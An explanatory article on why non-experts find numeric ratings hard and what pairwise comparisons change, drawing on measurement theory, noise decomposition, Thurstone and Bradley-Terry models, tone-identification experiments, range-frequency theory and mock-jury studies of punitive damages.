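# Why non-experts find it hard to give numeric scores, and what comparisons change

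## What a numeric score asks of the person who gives it

A numeric score, or rating, is a number that a judge gives to one item on a stated scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Researchers also call it a cardinal judgement. A comparison, or ordinal judgement, is a decision about which of two items is better. A ranking puts three or more items in order from best to worst. People use all three to choose among candidate solutions, which are competing answers, texts, designs or decisions. The judges are often non-experts, people without training or work experience in the items' field.

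*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples of non-experts being asked for a number. Workers on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone can do small online tasks for small payments, count the malaria parasites in a blood smear image. Students grade their classmates' homework. Jurors who set damages and people who fill in customer surveys are in a similar position.

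Numeric scores are practical to collect. A judge with a hundred essays reads each one once and gives it a score, and averaging the scores across judges takes no skill. Comparing every essay with every other would take 4,950 judgements, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. A score also seems to carry more information. As Shah and colleagues point out, a score out of 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison yields a single bit. Sorting the scores would recover people's comparisons if people compared two items by scoring each and then subtracting. However, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) offers the opposite explanation of how people judge, and there is separate evidence that they judge an item against whatever else they have just seen.

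### Three ways in which "7 out of 10" is vague

Suppose a town council asks residents to score several designs for a footbridge, and one resident gives a design 7 out of 10.

The resident's 7 has no unit, unlike a length of seven metres, and the step from 6 to 7 may not be as large as the step from 9 to 10. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the standard terms for different kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order; his example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal differences, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10.

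The distinction matters as soon as somebody takes an average. Stevens held that a statistic suits a scale only if the conclusions drawn from it stay the same under every legitimate change of numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates the idea with length, which we may record in inches or centimetres. On an ordinal scale, any renumbering that keeps the order is legitimate, but it can change which average is higher. Suppose two residents give one bridge 5 and 5 and another 3 and 8. The second bridge has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. If the numbers carry only order, the council could replace every 8 with a 6, and the first bridge would then have the higher average, 5 to 4.5.

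Stevens granted averaging a "pragmatic sanction" because it often gives fruitful results, but added that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his whole classification. The council's practical difficulty is that nobody knows how unequal the residents' steps are. Changing the number of steps doesn't solve this. Mohammad and Kiritchenko note in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation* that a coarse scale can leave a judge wanting to place an item between two points, while a fine one may overwhelm people and make them less consistent.

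The ends and the middle of the scale are also undefined. A 0 might mean the worst bridge imaginable or the weakest of the designs being scored. Labels help less than one would expect. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey in which interviewers asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw an eleven-rung ladder with "not at all successful" at the bottom and "extremely successful" at the top, but the rungs were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for the others. On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% chose one of the six lowest rungs, compared with 13% on the other ladder. This is probably because a 0 suggests the absence of success, whereas a −5 suggests outright failure.

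The same ambiguity affects people who later read the scores. In a small follow-up, Schwarz and colleagues showed 22 students another person's rating of his satisfaction with his health. The rating was always the second-lowest point on the scale, but some students saw that point labelled −4 and others saw it labelled 1. Students who saw −4 guessed that he had visited a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, while those who saw 1 guessed 1.0.

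This effect may well depend on the question, so measuring it once and subtracting it may not work. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) analysed answers from 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain about the effects of climate change, given on scales from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". The numbering again changed the answers, but in the opposite direction. On the question about people in the world, 82% chose a point below the middle when the scale ran from −5 to +5, against 71% when it ran from 0 to 10. People also chose the middle point more often when it was labelled 5 than when it was labelled 0. The differences were small by the usual standards (0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations).

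The person giving the score must also decide what to judge. "How good is this bridge?" could be a question about looks, cost, safety, or durability, so two residents who use the scale identically can still answer different questions. This is harder for non-experts, who may not know which properties an engineer would check, let alone be able to see them in a drawing.

Comparing two things does not require a unit or a scale with fixed endpoints. A resident who prefers one bridge to another does not have to decide what a 7 means. But the quality being judged is still undefined, because "better" is as vague as "good" until somebody specifies what the bridge should be better at.

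### Ann, Ben and the kinds of noise

Two judges, Ann and Ben, score candidate solutions X and Y out of 10.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 7 | 6 |

Both judges prefer X, and X has the higher average. Ben gives higher numbers for the same perceived quality, which is called miscalibration. This doesn't change the ranking as long as both judges score everything, because his extra four points go to both X and Y.

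Suppose there are too many items for every judge to score them all, so the organiser gives X to Ann and Y to Ben. X gets 5 and Y gets 8, so Y wins, although both judges think X is better by one point. With the opposite assignment, X wins by 9 to 4, which is the right order but a gap of five points instead of one. Subtracting each judge's average corrects for this when each judge has scored a fair sample of items. Here each judge has scored only one, so the subtraction leaves zero for both items. Asking for a comparison would avoid the mistake, but partly because the organiser would have to show both items to the same person.

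Keeping only the order of the scores can still discard useful information. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that methods that use the scores can beat methods that use only the order, even with no assumption about how the judges are miscalibrated.

This kind of problem is a form of noise, which is unwanted variation in judgements of the same item. Noise differs from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. One can measure noise without knowing the right answer, which is useful for items such as bridges and essays that may have no right answer. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divided noise by its source, and *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) sets out their definitions. Level noise is the difference between judges' average scores, as when Ben scores more generously than Ann. Pattern noise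 is the remaining disagreement over particular items, for instance because Ben especially likes suspension bridges. Part of the pattern noise is stable. The rest, called occasion noise, comes from passing causes such as fatigue or hurry, so Ann may score the same bridge differently on Monday and Friday.

The parts add up as squares. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies these ideas to cancer treatment, gives the sum:

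system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Ann's and Ben's averages are 4.5 and 8.5, each 2 points from the joint average of 6.5, so the squared level noise is 4. Both put X one point above Y, so the pattern noise is zero. If Ben swaps his two scores, giving X 8 and Y 9, the squared level noise is still 4. Relative to their own averages, Ann now has X at +0.5 and Y at −0.5, and Ben has the reverse, so the squared pattern noise is 0.25 and the total is 4.25. A comparison removes the level noise, which is nearly all of the total, and leaves the pattern noise, which is the only part that bears on which item is better.

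Comparisons remove only some of the occasion noise in a person's judgments. A judge in a generous mood tends to see more merit in both items, so the effect cancels out when the judge compares them. Other lapses don't cancel out, and neither removing the scale nor professional training eliminates them. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged whether the patient needed surgery in each of 19 test cases. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed over time.

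Studies of scores and comparisons usually summarize such differences as agreement, meaning how closely judges' answers match. A correlation measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together, while kappa measures how often they give the same answer beyond what chance would produce: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The two measures are not interchangeable. If Ben scored each of a hundred varied items four points above Ann, their correlation would be 1 and their kappa zero or below.

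### Building a scale from comparisons

Comparisons don't require people to choose a unit or endpoints for a scale, but they also seem to lose information about how far apart the items are. The psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to recover those distances in his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. His materials included handwriting specimens and children's drawings, whose quality people can see but can't measure with an instrument.

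He began with the fact that people are inconsistent. Show someone the same two specimens on several occasions, and the verdict will sometimes change. Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces an impression which fluctuates around a most common value, and that on each occasion the judge prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. When two specimens are far apart in quality, the fluctuations rarely reverse the order. When they are close, reversals are frequent. The proportion of judgements in favour of one specimen therefore reveals the distance between them. In full:

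S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations, which is high when a generous mood raises both. x₁₂ is the observed proportion of judgements favouring the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. It is zero for an even split and positive when more than half the judgements favour the first specimen. In the simplest version, the fluctuations are equal in size and independent, and the formula becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂, with the size of one fluctuation as the unit. A specimen that wins 76% of the time is almost exactly one unit better.

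The scale's unit comes from the judgements themselves, and its zero is whichever specimen the researcher picks as the origin. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit "frankly subjective" but thought the method sound because it allows checks of internal consistency. Those checks don't show that the judges have good taste. *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains that the proportions count similar judgements, since there is no outside standard by which a single judgement could be correct. Non-experts could therefore produce a consistent scale that measures something other than what the researcher intended.

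Thurstone's first requirement was to specify what the judges are to compare. He worked out his law of comparative judgment for one person judging the same pairs many times, and then extended it to groups. But he warned that the group must not be split by prejudices for or against particular features of the things being compared. If half the town judges bridges by looks and half by cost, the resulting scale averages the answers to two different questions.

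Most later work uses a close relative of Thurstone's law, the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which developers of AI systems now use to learn from people's choices between two outputs. Each item i has a quality value s_i, and the probability that it beats item j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two items with equal values each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. An item whose value is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose value is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between values, so adding ten to every value changes nothing. In practice, researchers start with the observed choices and find the values that make those choices most probable. For a single pair, if one item wins 73 comparisons out of 100, its estimated value is higher by ln(73/27), or about 1.

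With more items, one can run the sort of check Thurstone had in mind. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C about 88% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, a single scale of quality does not describe the judges' choices, and a plausible reason is that the quality they were judging was left undefined.

The model also needs a chain of comparisons that connects all the items, as Shah and colleagues note. If the residents compare suspension bridges only with each other, and arches only with each other, no calculation can place the best arch against the best suspension bridge. The distances between items come entirely from disagreement. Ann and Ben both chose X over Y, and these two choices alone give no finite estimate of the gap, because a larger gap always fits better. Ann's scores of 5 and 4 did record a gap, though only in her own unit.

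## Numbering tones by ear: why people cannot hold a fixed scale

If Ann used the same unit for every item, an organiser could learn it and convert her scores into Ben's unit. Psychologists have tested whether people can hold a scale steady, usually with simple items such as tones. In an absolute identification experiment, a listener hears one tone at a time from a fixed set and identifies it by number, with 1 for the lowest, 2 for the next lowest, and so on. The tones differ in only one respect and each has a correct number, so the researcher can count the mistakes.

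*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed the early experiments. In one, listeners assigned numbers to tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and were told the correct number after each answer. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four. With five or more they often made mistakes, and with fourteen they made many.

Miller expressed these results in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. As the set of tones grew, the information in the listeners' answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which corresponds to about six tones (2^2.5 is 5.7). However many tones the researcher used, listeners could sort them into only about six classes without error. The limits for other qualities were similar:

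| Quality | Limit in bits | Levels a person can name without error |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.9 | about 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Length of a line | 2.6 to 3.0 | 6 to 8 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.2 to 3.9 | 10 to 15 |

Across all the qualities Miller had figures for, people could identify about six and a half levels on average, or 2.6 bits. Spreading the tones over a frequency range about 20 times wider had almost no effect on how many people could identify. Someone who can name five high tones, and separately five low ones, still gets confused when all ten are in the same set.

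People are far better at comparing two tones than at naming one. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) had 120 students name tones from sets of 6, 8 or 10, with neighbouring tones 6% or 12% apart in frequency. The students almost always knew whether a tone was higher or lower than the one before it, and only 1.2% of their answers moved in the wrong direction. But their answers carried only about 1.4 bits of information about which tone had played, enough to name two or three tones reliably. Doubling the gap between neighbours made no significant difference to accuracy in the sets of 8 and 10. The paper also cites an estimate that the numbers people assign to magnitudes are about a hundred times as variable as their judgements when telling two magnitudes apart.

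### Judging each tone against the last one

Since the students could hear the differences, their difficulty probably lay in attaching numbers to what they heard. Most theories, including those built on Thurstone's idea of fluctuating impressions, assume that a listener has a lasting internal scale and reads each tone off it with some error. Stewart and colleagues propose that people keep no such scale, or at least don't use it. The listener remembers the last tone and its number, notices how far the new tone is above or below it, and adds the difference. If the last tone was a 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the answer is 6. In simplified form:

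answer = correct number of the last tone + perceived difference in steps + noise

The noise arises when the listener converts the difference between the last tone and the new one into a number, and it grows with how many answers are still possible. In a set of ten, if the last tone was number 4 and the new one is higher, the listener has six possible answers. If the last tone was number 8, there are only two. Widening the gaps between tones doesn't reduce this noise, which would explain why wider gaps help so little.

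Much of the evidence for this account comes from sequence effects, the influence of earlier items on the current answer. Listeners' answers fall too close to the previous tone (assimilation) and, to a lesser degree, too far from tones further back (contrast). In the model, both effects arise because a little of the previous difference between tones carries over into the current one. Suppose the tones are 2, 8 and 5, and a tenth of the previous difference carries over. The real step from 8 to 5 is −3, and a tenth of the step from 2 to 8 is +0.6. The listener therefore perceives a step of −2.4 and arrives at 5.6, which is too close to 8 and too far from 2.

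Sequence effects alone don't show that people lack an internal scale, because earlier tones could also bias someone who has one. But in that case, weakening the bias should make the person more accurate. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified eight loudnesses, each played at random as a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, but accuracy fell. This makes sense if people need the previous sound to judge the current one.

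Stewart and colleagues then tested the account with false feedback. Nineteen students named ten tones, and on 5% of trials the "correct answer" on the screen was off by one. After false feedback, their next answer shifted in the same direction by 0.57 of a step on average. The shift also appeared when the false feedback confirmed a student's wrong answer. This counts against the explanation that students moved a whole internal scale to correct a perceived mistake, because these students had no reason to think they had made one. The model fits the result imperfectly, since it predicts a shift of a full step. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the students were also using the tone before last.

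Nobody can tell a resident the correct score for a footbridge, so experiments without feedback are closer to most real scoring. In *Autocorrelation in category judgement* (Laming, 2023), four people identified ten loudnesses, with 3,000 trials under each condition. Without feedback, when the same loudness came twice in a row, the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.52 to 0.74. If the first answer was too high, the second usually was too. The correlation was much lower after a large jump in loudness, and feedback weakened the whole pattern.

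Laming's explanation goes further than that of Stewart and colleagues. He argues that people judge only whether a tone is louder than the last one, softer, or about the same, and that even their sense of the size of the difference is unreliable. Each answer becomes the starting point for the next, so the starting point drifts. The listener's expectation, formed from the tones heard so far, limits this drift.

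Laming's results suggest that the effect of a reference point, an example whose number the organiser fixes in advance, doesn't last. In another condition, listeners heard one loudness, labelled 100, ten times before each block of 100 tones. They then gave each tone a number in proportion to its loudness, so a tone that seemed twice as loud as the reference was 200. When a tone came twice in a row, the correlation between the two answers still ranged from 0.38 to 0.91, depending on the listener. Four listeners is a small sample, but they seem to have kept judging each tone against the one before it.

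### The case for stored standards

Several findings suggest that people remember absolute magnitudes to some extent. Stewart and colleagues cite experiments that count against their own view, in which researchers changed the loudness of the whole set of tones from one day to the next. People's answers leaned towards the previous day's numbering, so some memory of the old loudnesses must have lasted overnight. Stewart and colleagues accept this, but think the memory is either too vague to identify tones or, for some reason, unused.

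Unevenly spaced tones are another difficulty. People confuse tones of 60 and 62 decibels more often when the third tone in the set is at 54 decibels than when it is at 58. As Laming points out, this seems to require some absolute sense of how far 54 is from 60. Stewart and colleagues can fit the data, but only by letting the boundaries between answers vary with the set. In *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, Stewart and Matthews concede that uneven spacing requires long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out, but argue that a person could have this knowledge without storing a link between each magnitude and its number.

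Brown, Marley and Lacouture, in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), also object that the model predicts most of people's choices but not how long they take to make them. They found that accuracy rises after a large jump between tones, and that the model could reproduce this only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the rise when fitted to trial-by-trial data instead of averages, although it underestimates the size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* challenges the model more directly, presenting two experiments as evidence that people do not identify items by relative judgement. If judging differences is itself hard, people are unlikely to rely on it for every answer.

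This dispute is mostly about mechanism. Both sides need to explain why people can name so few tones and why the previous tone affects the answer. A vague stored scale would cause an organiser much the same trouble as no scale, though the vague one might improve with training.

### A rating as a compromise between range and rank

The last item is not the only one that matters. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that a rating depends on the whole set of items a person has in mind. According to his range-frequency theory, people try to do two things at once. They spread the scale evenly between the lowest and the highest item, and they also try to use each point on the scale equally often. When the items are unevenly spread, these aims conflict, and the rating is a compromise:

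J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the rating. R is the rating the item would get based only on its place in the range, and F is the rating it would get based only on its rank. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. In experiments it is generally about 0.5, but it rises when the presentation draws attention to the ends of the range.

Suppose a judge rates four items on a scale from 1 to 7, with w = 0.5, and one item has an underlying value of 30. The other three are either 10, 20 and 90 or 10, 80 and 90. In both sets, 30 is a quarter of the way from the lowest value to the highest, so R = 1 + 6 × 0.25 = 2.5. In the first set, 30 ranks third from the bottom, two of the three steps up, so F = 1 + 6 × 2/3 = 5. In the second set, it ranks second, so F = 1 + 6 × 1/3 = 3.

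| Items in the set | R for the 30 | F for the 30 | Rating of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 90 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 10, 30, 80, 90 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.75 |

The same item loses a full point because one of its neighbours changed from 20 to 80. Under the theory, a better item can even get a lower rating than a worse one. If we replace the 30 in the second set with a 40, R is 3.25, F is 3, and the rating is 3.125. This is still lower than the 3.75 that the 30 received in the first set, although someone who saw the 30 and the 40 side by side might well prefer the 40.

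The theory predicts that scores within a single set will put the items in the right order. But many organisers have to split a large pile into batches and compare scores across them, and those comparisons can be wrong. Ann and Ben had this problem because of miscalibration, but even one perfectly consistent judge can have it after scoring strong bridges on Monday and weak ones on Friday. Subtracting each batch's average would make the comparison worse if the Monday bridges really were better.

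The range people have in mind may also differ from what they have seen. In one experiment, people played a simulated gambling game in which they could win up to $200 but lose no more than $100. They rated the largest loss as only moderately dissatisfying, perhaps because they imagined they could have lost $200. Someone who sees only one case has to imagine the entire range, which may be related to the pull towards the midpoint when mock jurors see a single case.

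Range-frequency theory requires more memory than the account of Stewart and colleagues, because the judge must know at least roughly where the ends of the set are and where most of the items lie. Both accounts could be partly right. The judge may slowly form a picture of the set that determines roughly where an item goes on the scale, and the previous item may then shift that placement.

### From tones to essays and bridges

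Sequence effects also occur in judgements of things other than tones. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes an analysis of the "Idol" television singing contests in which singers who followed a weak contestant tended to get worse evaluations than singers who followed a strong one. This is assimilation again, although the researchers presumably did not control the running order. Other researchers have found assimilation in estimates of prices, scores for Olympic athletes and ratings of essays. *Sequential effects in preference decision* reports that people's liking for one item carries over to the next even when they have no outside standard and can judge only by their own feelings.

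These effects would be hard to correct for because their direction can change. In a gymnastics experiment mentioned in the attractiveness paper, scores showed assimilation when judges believed that successive gymnasts had the same nationality, and contrast when they believed the nationalities differed. An essay might therefore gain from following a good one if the two seem alike, and lose if they seem different. Expertise doesn't guarantee a common scale either. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* notes that judges' scores can differ significantly even in sports with written guidelines and extensive training.

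The limit of about six levels is harder to apply to candidate solutions, which differ in many ways at once, as faces and words do. Miller thought this was why people can recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words. He describes an experiment with tones that varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness, duration and location. Each could take five values, and listeners rated them separately. Their answers carried 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 kinds of tone. But that is only 1.2 bits per quality, or slightly more than two levels, so listeners were judging each quality rather crudely.

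By analogy, a reader might be able to tell many essays apart while judging the clarity, accuracy and originality of each only roughly. This is a reason to ask about each quality separately. A single overall score requires the reader to combine them into one judgement, and the limit for one-dimensional judgements may then apply again, though none of these experiments tested that.

The advantage of comparisons is probably also smaller for bridges. Almost anyone can hear which of two well-separated tones is higher, and there is a right answer. But if one bridge is cheaper and the other more attractive, a non-expert may find choosing between them as hard as scoring them. The hundredfold difference in variability is therefore a poor guide to how much comparisons would help with bridges.

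Complex items could be easier to score consistently than tones. A judge hears a tone for only half a second, but can reread an essay or go back to an earlier one. Stewart and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on long-term standards when there was more time between items, or when the instructions suggested a long-term frame of reference. A judge who works slowly, with examples to hand, may depend less on the previous item.

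### Practice and the number of scale points

Practice helps a little. The students in the experiment by Stewart and colleagues heard 840 tones, with the correct answer after each, but their accuracy more or less levelled off after the first 240. Other studies have also found small gains, although Stewart and colleagues cite one with a larger effect. Miller says a musically sophisticated person with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 pitches, which he can't explain. So some people can hold a lasting internal scale, but most listeners don't acquire one through brief practice.

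Feedback may matter more than repetition. Laming's listeners tended to give answers that were too close to the middle of the scale. For each true step up in loudness, their average answer rose by between 0.62 and 0.92 of a step without feedback, and by between 0.71 and 0.98 with it. All four listeners improved, but the feedback condition always came last, after 6,000 trials, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Feedback also requires correct answers, and for essays or bridges an organiser could supply them only by treating somebody's scores as correct.

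Adding points to the scale does not seem to add much information. In an experiment that Miller describes, people reported the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the positions that the researchers showed. The answers carried about 3.25 bits either way. Miller observed that psychologists had long used seven-point scales because finer ones seemed to add little, and he thought the results for pitch supported this practice. Too few points lose information, since a three-point scale can carry at most 1.6 bits. These figures suggest using between five and ten points for a single simple quality. However, they describe what one person can convey in one judgement, and an average over many people can be more precise than any one person's score.

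A finer scale may even strengthen the influence of earlier answers. *Belief updating in decision-variable space* reports that more fine-grained choices pull later ones towards them more strongly. Older identification experiments showed a similar pattern, but they usually increased the number of items and the number of possible answers together. The one study that separated the two found no significant effect of the number of answers. A coarser scale doesn't remove the problem. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, found strong sequence effects when people sorted simple items into categories. In a related experiment with only two categories, low tones and high tones, people were highly accurate only when comparing a tone with the previous one was enough to give the answer. For example, a tone lower than one they knew to be low also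 had to be low.

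## Mock jurors setting dollar awards

In many American courts, jurors can set punitive damages at any sum from zero upwards, whereas participants in most of these experiments had a maximum score. Punitive damages are money that a defendant pays on top of compensation, as a punishment and to deter others. Unlike a 7 out of 10, an award in dollars has a familiar unit, and zero plainly means no punishment, but awards still vary enormously. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* reports that in two identical cases against BMW in Alabama, argued before the same judge, one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

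Two juries might award different sums because they disagree about how badly the defendant behaved, or because they agree about that but disagree about how much money it calls for. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reported an experiment that separates these possibilities. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) described the same experiment for lawyers.

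### One set of cases, three questions

The researchers recruited people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. They wrote ten short stories in which a customer sues a company over a personal injury. They produced 28 versions by changing the size of the company and, in four of the stories, the severity of the injury. Each person read one version of every story and learned that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group scored how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. A second group scored how severely the company should be punished, also from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

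Sunstein and colleagues report 899 participants, as does *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999), a later paper that reanalyses the data. *Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism*, an online essay on Read the Sequences that retells the study, gives 867 but quotes the same results. The 1999 paper reports an average of about 107 answers for each combination of case and question, which fits 899 people judging ten cases each. With 867 people, the average would be 103. The figure of 899 therefore applies to all the results below.

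Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade measured how much of the variance in people's answers came from differences between the cases. The share would be 100% if everyone agreed on the number for each case, and about zero if the answers had nothing to do with the case. They then replaced each person's answers with ranks, which kept only the person's order of cases, and repeated the calculation.

| Question | Share of variance from the cases, original answers | Same share, ranks |
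|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 49% | 58% |
| Punitive damages in dollars | 6% | 51% |

Knowing which case a juror had read was almost no help in predicting the dollar award, but it helped considerably in predicting whether the award would be among that juror's larger or smaller ones. When each juror's awards were converted to ranks, they distinguished the cases better than the outrage scores did.

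Juries set real awards, so the researchers also built artificial juries. For each of the 28 cases, they drew twelve answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They repeated this process 60 times and checked how well one set of verdicts matched another. The typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. For the case with the highest punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, and 95% of the artificial juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. With 30 members per jury, the correlation for dollars rose to 0.80.

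Sunstein and colleagues describe the moral judgements as remarkably widely shared. When they averaged the punishment scores within groups defined by sex, ethnicity, income, education and age, the averages put the cases in almost the same order, with a median correlation of 0.99. Women were harsher than men by 0.37 of a point. The correlations are so high partly because averaging over many people removes individual disagreements. Among individual jurors, about half the variance in the punishment scores came from something other than the case. Sunstein and colleagues limit their claim to injuries caused by products, and say that groups might disagree more about, for example, racial discrimination.

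### Private starting levels

The researchers' explanation comes from studies of how people judge loudness and brightness. A bounded scale, such as 0 to 6, has a description at each end, while an unbounded scale starts at a meaningful zero and has no top. Psychologists who use an unbounded scale usually give listeners a reference point, called a modulus. Without it, each listener invents their own. If one listener rates a sound 200 and a louder one 500, another who rates the first sound 10 will probably rate the louder one about 25. They agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers are far apart.

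A juror setting punitive damages also uses a scale that has a zero but no upper limit, and nobody has told the juror how many dollars any particular case is worth. Suppose two jurors, Ann and Ben, agree entirely on how three cases compare, but Ben starts from a dollar level 20 times higher than Ann's.

| | Mild case | Middling case | Serious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $50,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
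| Ben | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

Ann and Ben both think the serious case deserves ten times as much as the mild one. However, if Ben judges the mild case and Ann judges the serious one, the less blameworthy defendant pays twice as much. Subtracting each juror's average award wouldn't correct for this, because Ben's awards are 20 times Ann's, not a fixed amount higher. Dividing by the average would, but this wouldn't work in a real trial, where a juror judges only one case.

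A scale from 0 to 6 limits this problem because jurors can't go above 6 or below 0, even though the labels at its ends are vague. On the dollar scale, people who gave higher awards on average also varied much more from case to case, with a correlation of 0.90 between a person's average award and the spread of their awards. A few very large awards can therefore obscure the differences between cases. When the researchers asked what had been hardest about the task, people emphasised choosing the dollar amounts.

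Private starting levels are probably not the whole explanation. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade also analysed the logarithms of the awards. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so if Ben always awards 20 times as much as Ann, the base-10 logarithms of his awards are always 1.3 higher than hers, and the difference in starting level remains. Yet the share of variance that came from the cases rose from 6% to 42%, mostly, it seems, because logarithms shrink the enormous awards that dominate the original figures. Ranking each person's awards removes the starting level completely, but raised the share only to 51%. The effects of starting levels and enormous awards overlap, because jurors with high starting levels presumably gave many of the enormous awards.

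The dollar awards also varied with the size of the company, which had no significant effect on the outrage or punishment scores. Jurors awarded an average of $1,009,994 against large companies and $526,398 against medium-sized ones. This makes sense if jurors want the punishment to hurt, because the same sum hurts a large company less. The severity of the injury didn't affect outrage, but greater severity raised the punishment scores slightly and the average award from $727,599 to $1,171,251. Anyone who replaces the dollar question with a score has to account for the company's size in some other way.

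### A case seen alone

Unlike jurors in a trial, people in the experiment judged ten cases in quick succession. To see whether this mattered, the researchers put the first case in a separate envelope, and people judged it before they saw the other nine. The researchers could then compare the scores people gave a case when they judged it alone with the scores it got when they judged it after others.

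People who saw a case alone tended to score it closer to the middle of the scale than people who saw it among other cases, who scored serious cases higher and mild ones lower. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to caution, but it could also be because people who see only one case have to imagine the range. Either way, jurors who see a single case will distinguish less sharply between good and bad conduct than participants who saw several.

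The effect is much smaller than that of using dollars. When people judged in isolation a case involving a large company, the case still accounted for 40% of the variance in punishment scores, compared with 3% for dollar awards, according to figures in a later paper by the same team. A bounded scale therefore keeps most of its advantage without a comparison, but it isn't a substitute for one.

### When jurors deliberate

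The first study simulated juries by taking medians, but real jurors talk to each other. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested whether discussion brings the awards closer together. They assigned 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, to 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury watched a video about one of 15 injury cases and read the same text on paper. The jurors first wrote down a private judgement, then had 30 minutes to agree on a verdict. They did this once in dollars and once on a punishment scale from 0 to 8, in an order that varied between juries. The analysis covers the 401 juries that reached both verdicts.

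Discussion raised the awards, especially in the most serious cases. Each figure in this table is the average of the median awards for five cases.

| Cases | Individuals before discussion | Juries |
|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest awards | $750,000 | $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | $380,000 | $800,000 |
| Five with the lowest awards | $25,000 | $30,000 |

On the punishment scale, discussion raised the average for the five most serious cases from 5.06 to 5.36 and lowered the average for the five mildest from 1.84 to 1.54. Psychologists call this group polarization, which means that a group that leans one way tends to lean further that way after discussion. If most jurors start out angry, most of the arguments they hear will favour severity, and they may also not want to seem less concerned than the others. Dollar awards in the mild cases had little room to fall, since many jurors already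 wanted to award nothing, while awards in the serious cases had no upper limit.

One jury whose members had privately chosen awards between $200,000 and $10 million agreed on $50 million. In the working paper, 21% of the dollar verdicts matched or exceeded the jury's highest private judgement, while *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the figure as 27%.

Juries still had trouble turning a moral judgement into dollars after discussion. Among juries that had agreed on a punishment of exactly 4, which the scale described as "substantial", the middle 80% of awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million, and one jury awarded $100 million. This spread is good evidence for the researchers' diagnosis, since these juries had the same score, the same compensation and a company of about the same size. The order of the two tasks made no significant difference, so agreeing on a punishment score first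 did little to make awards more consistent.

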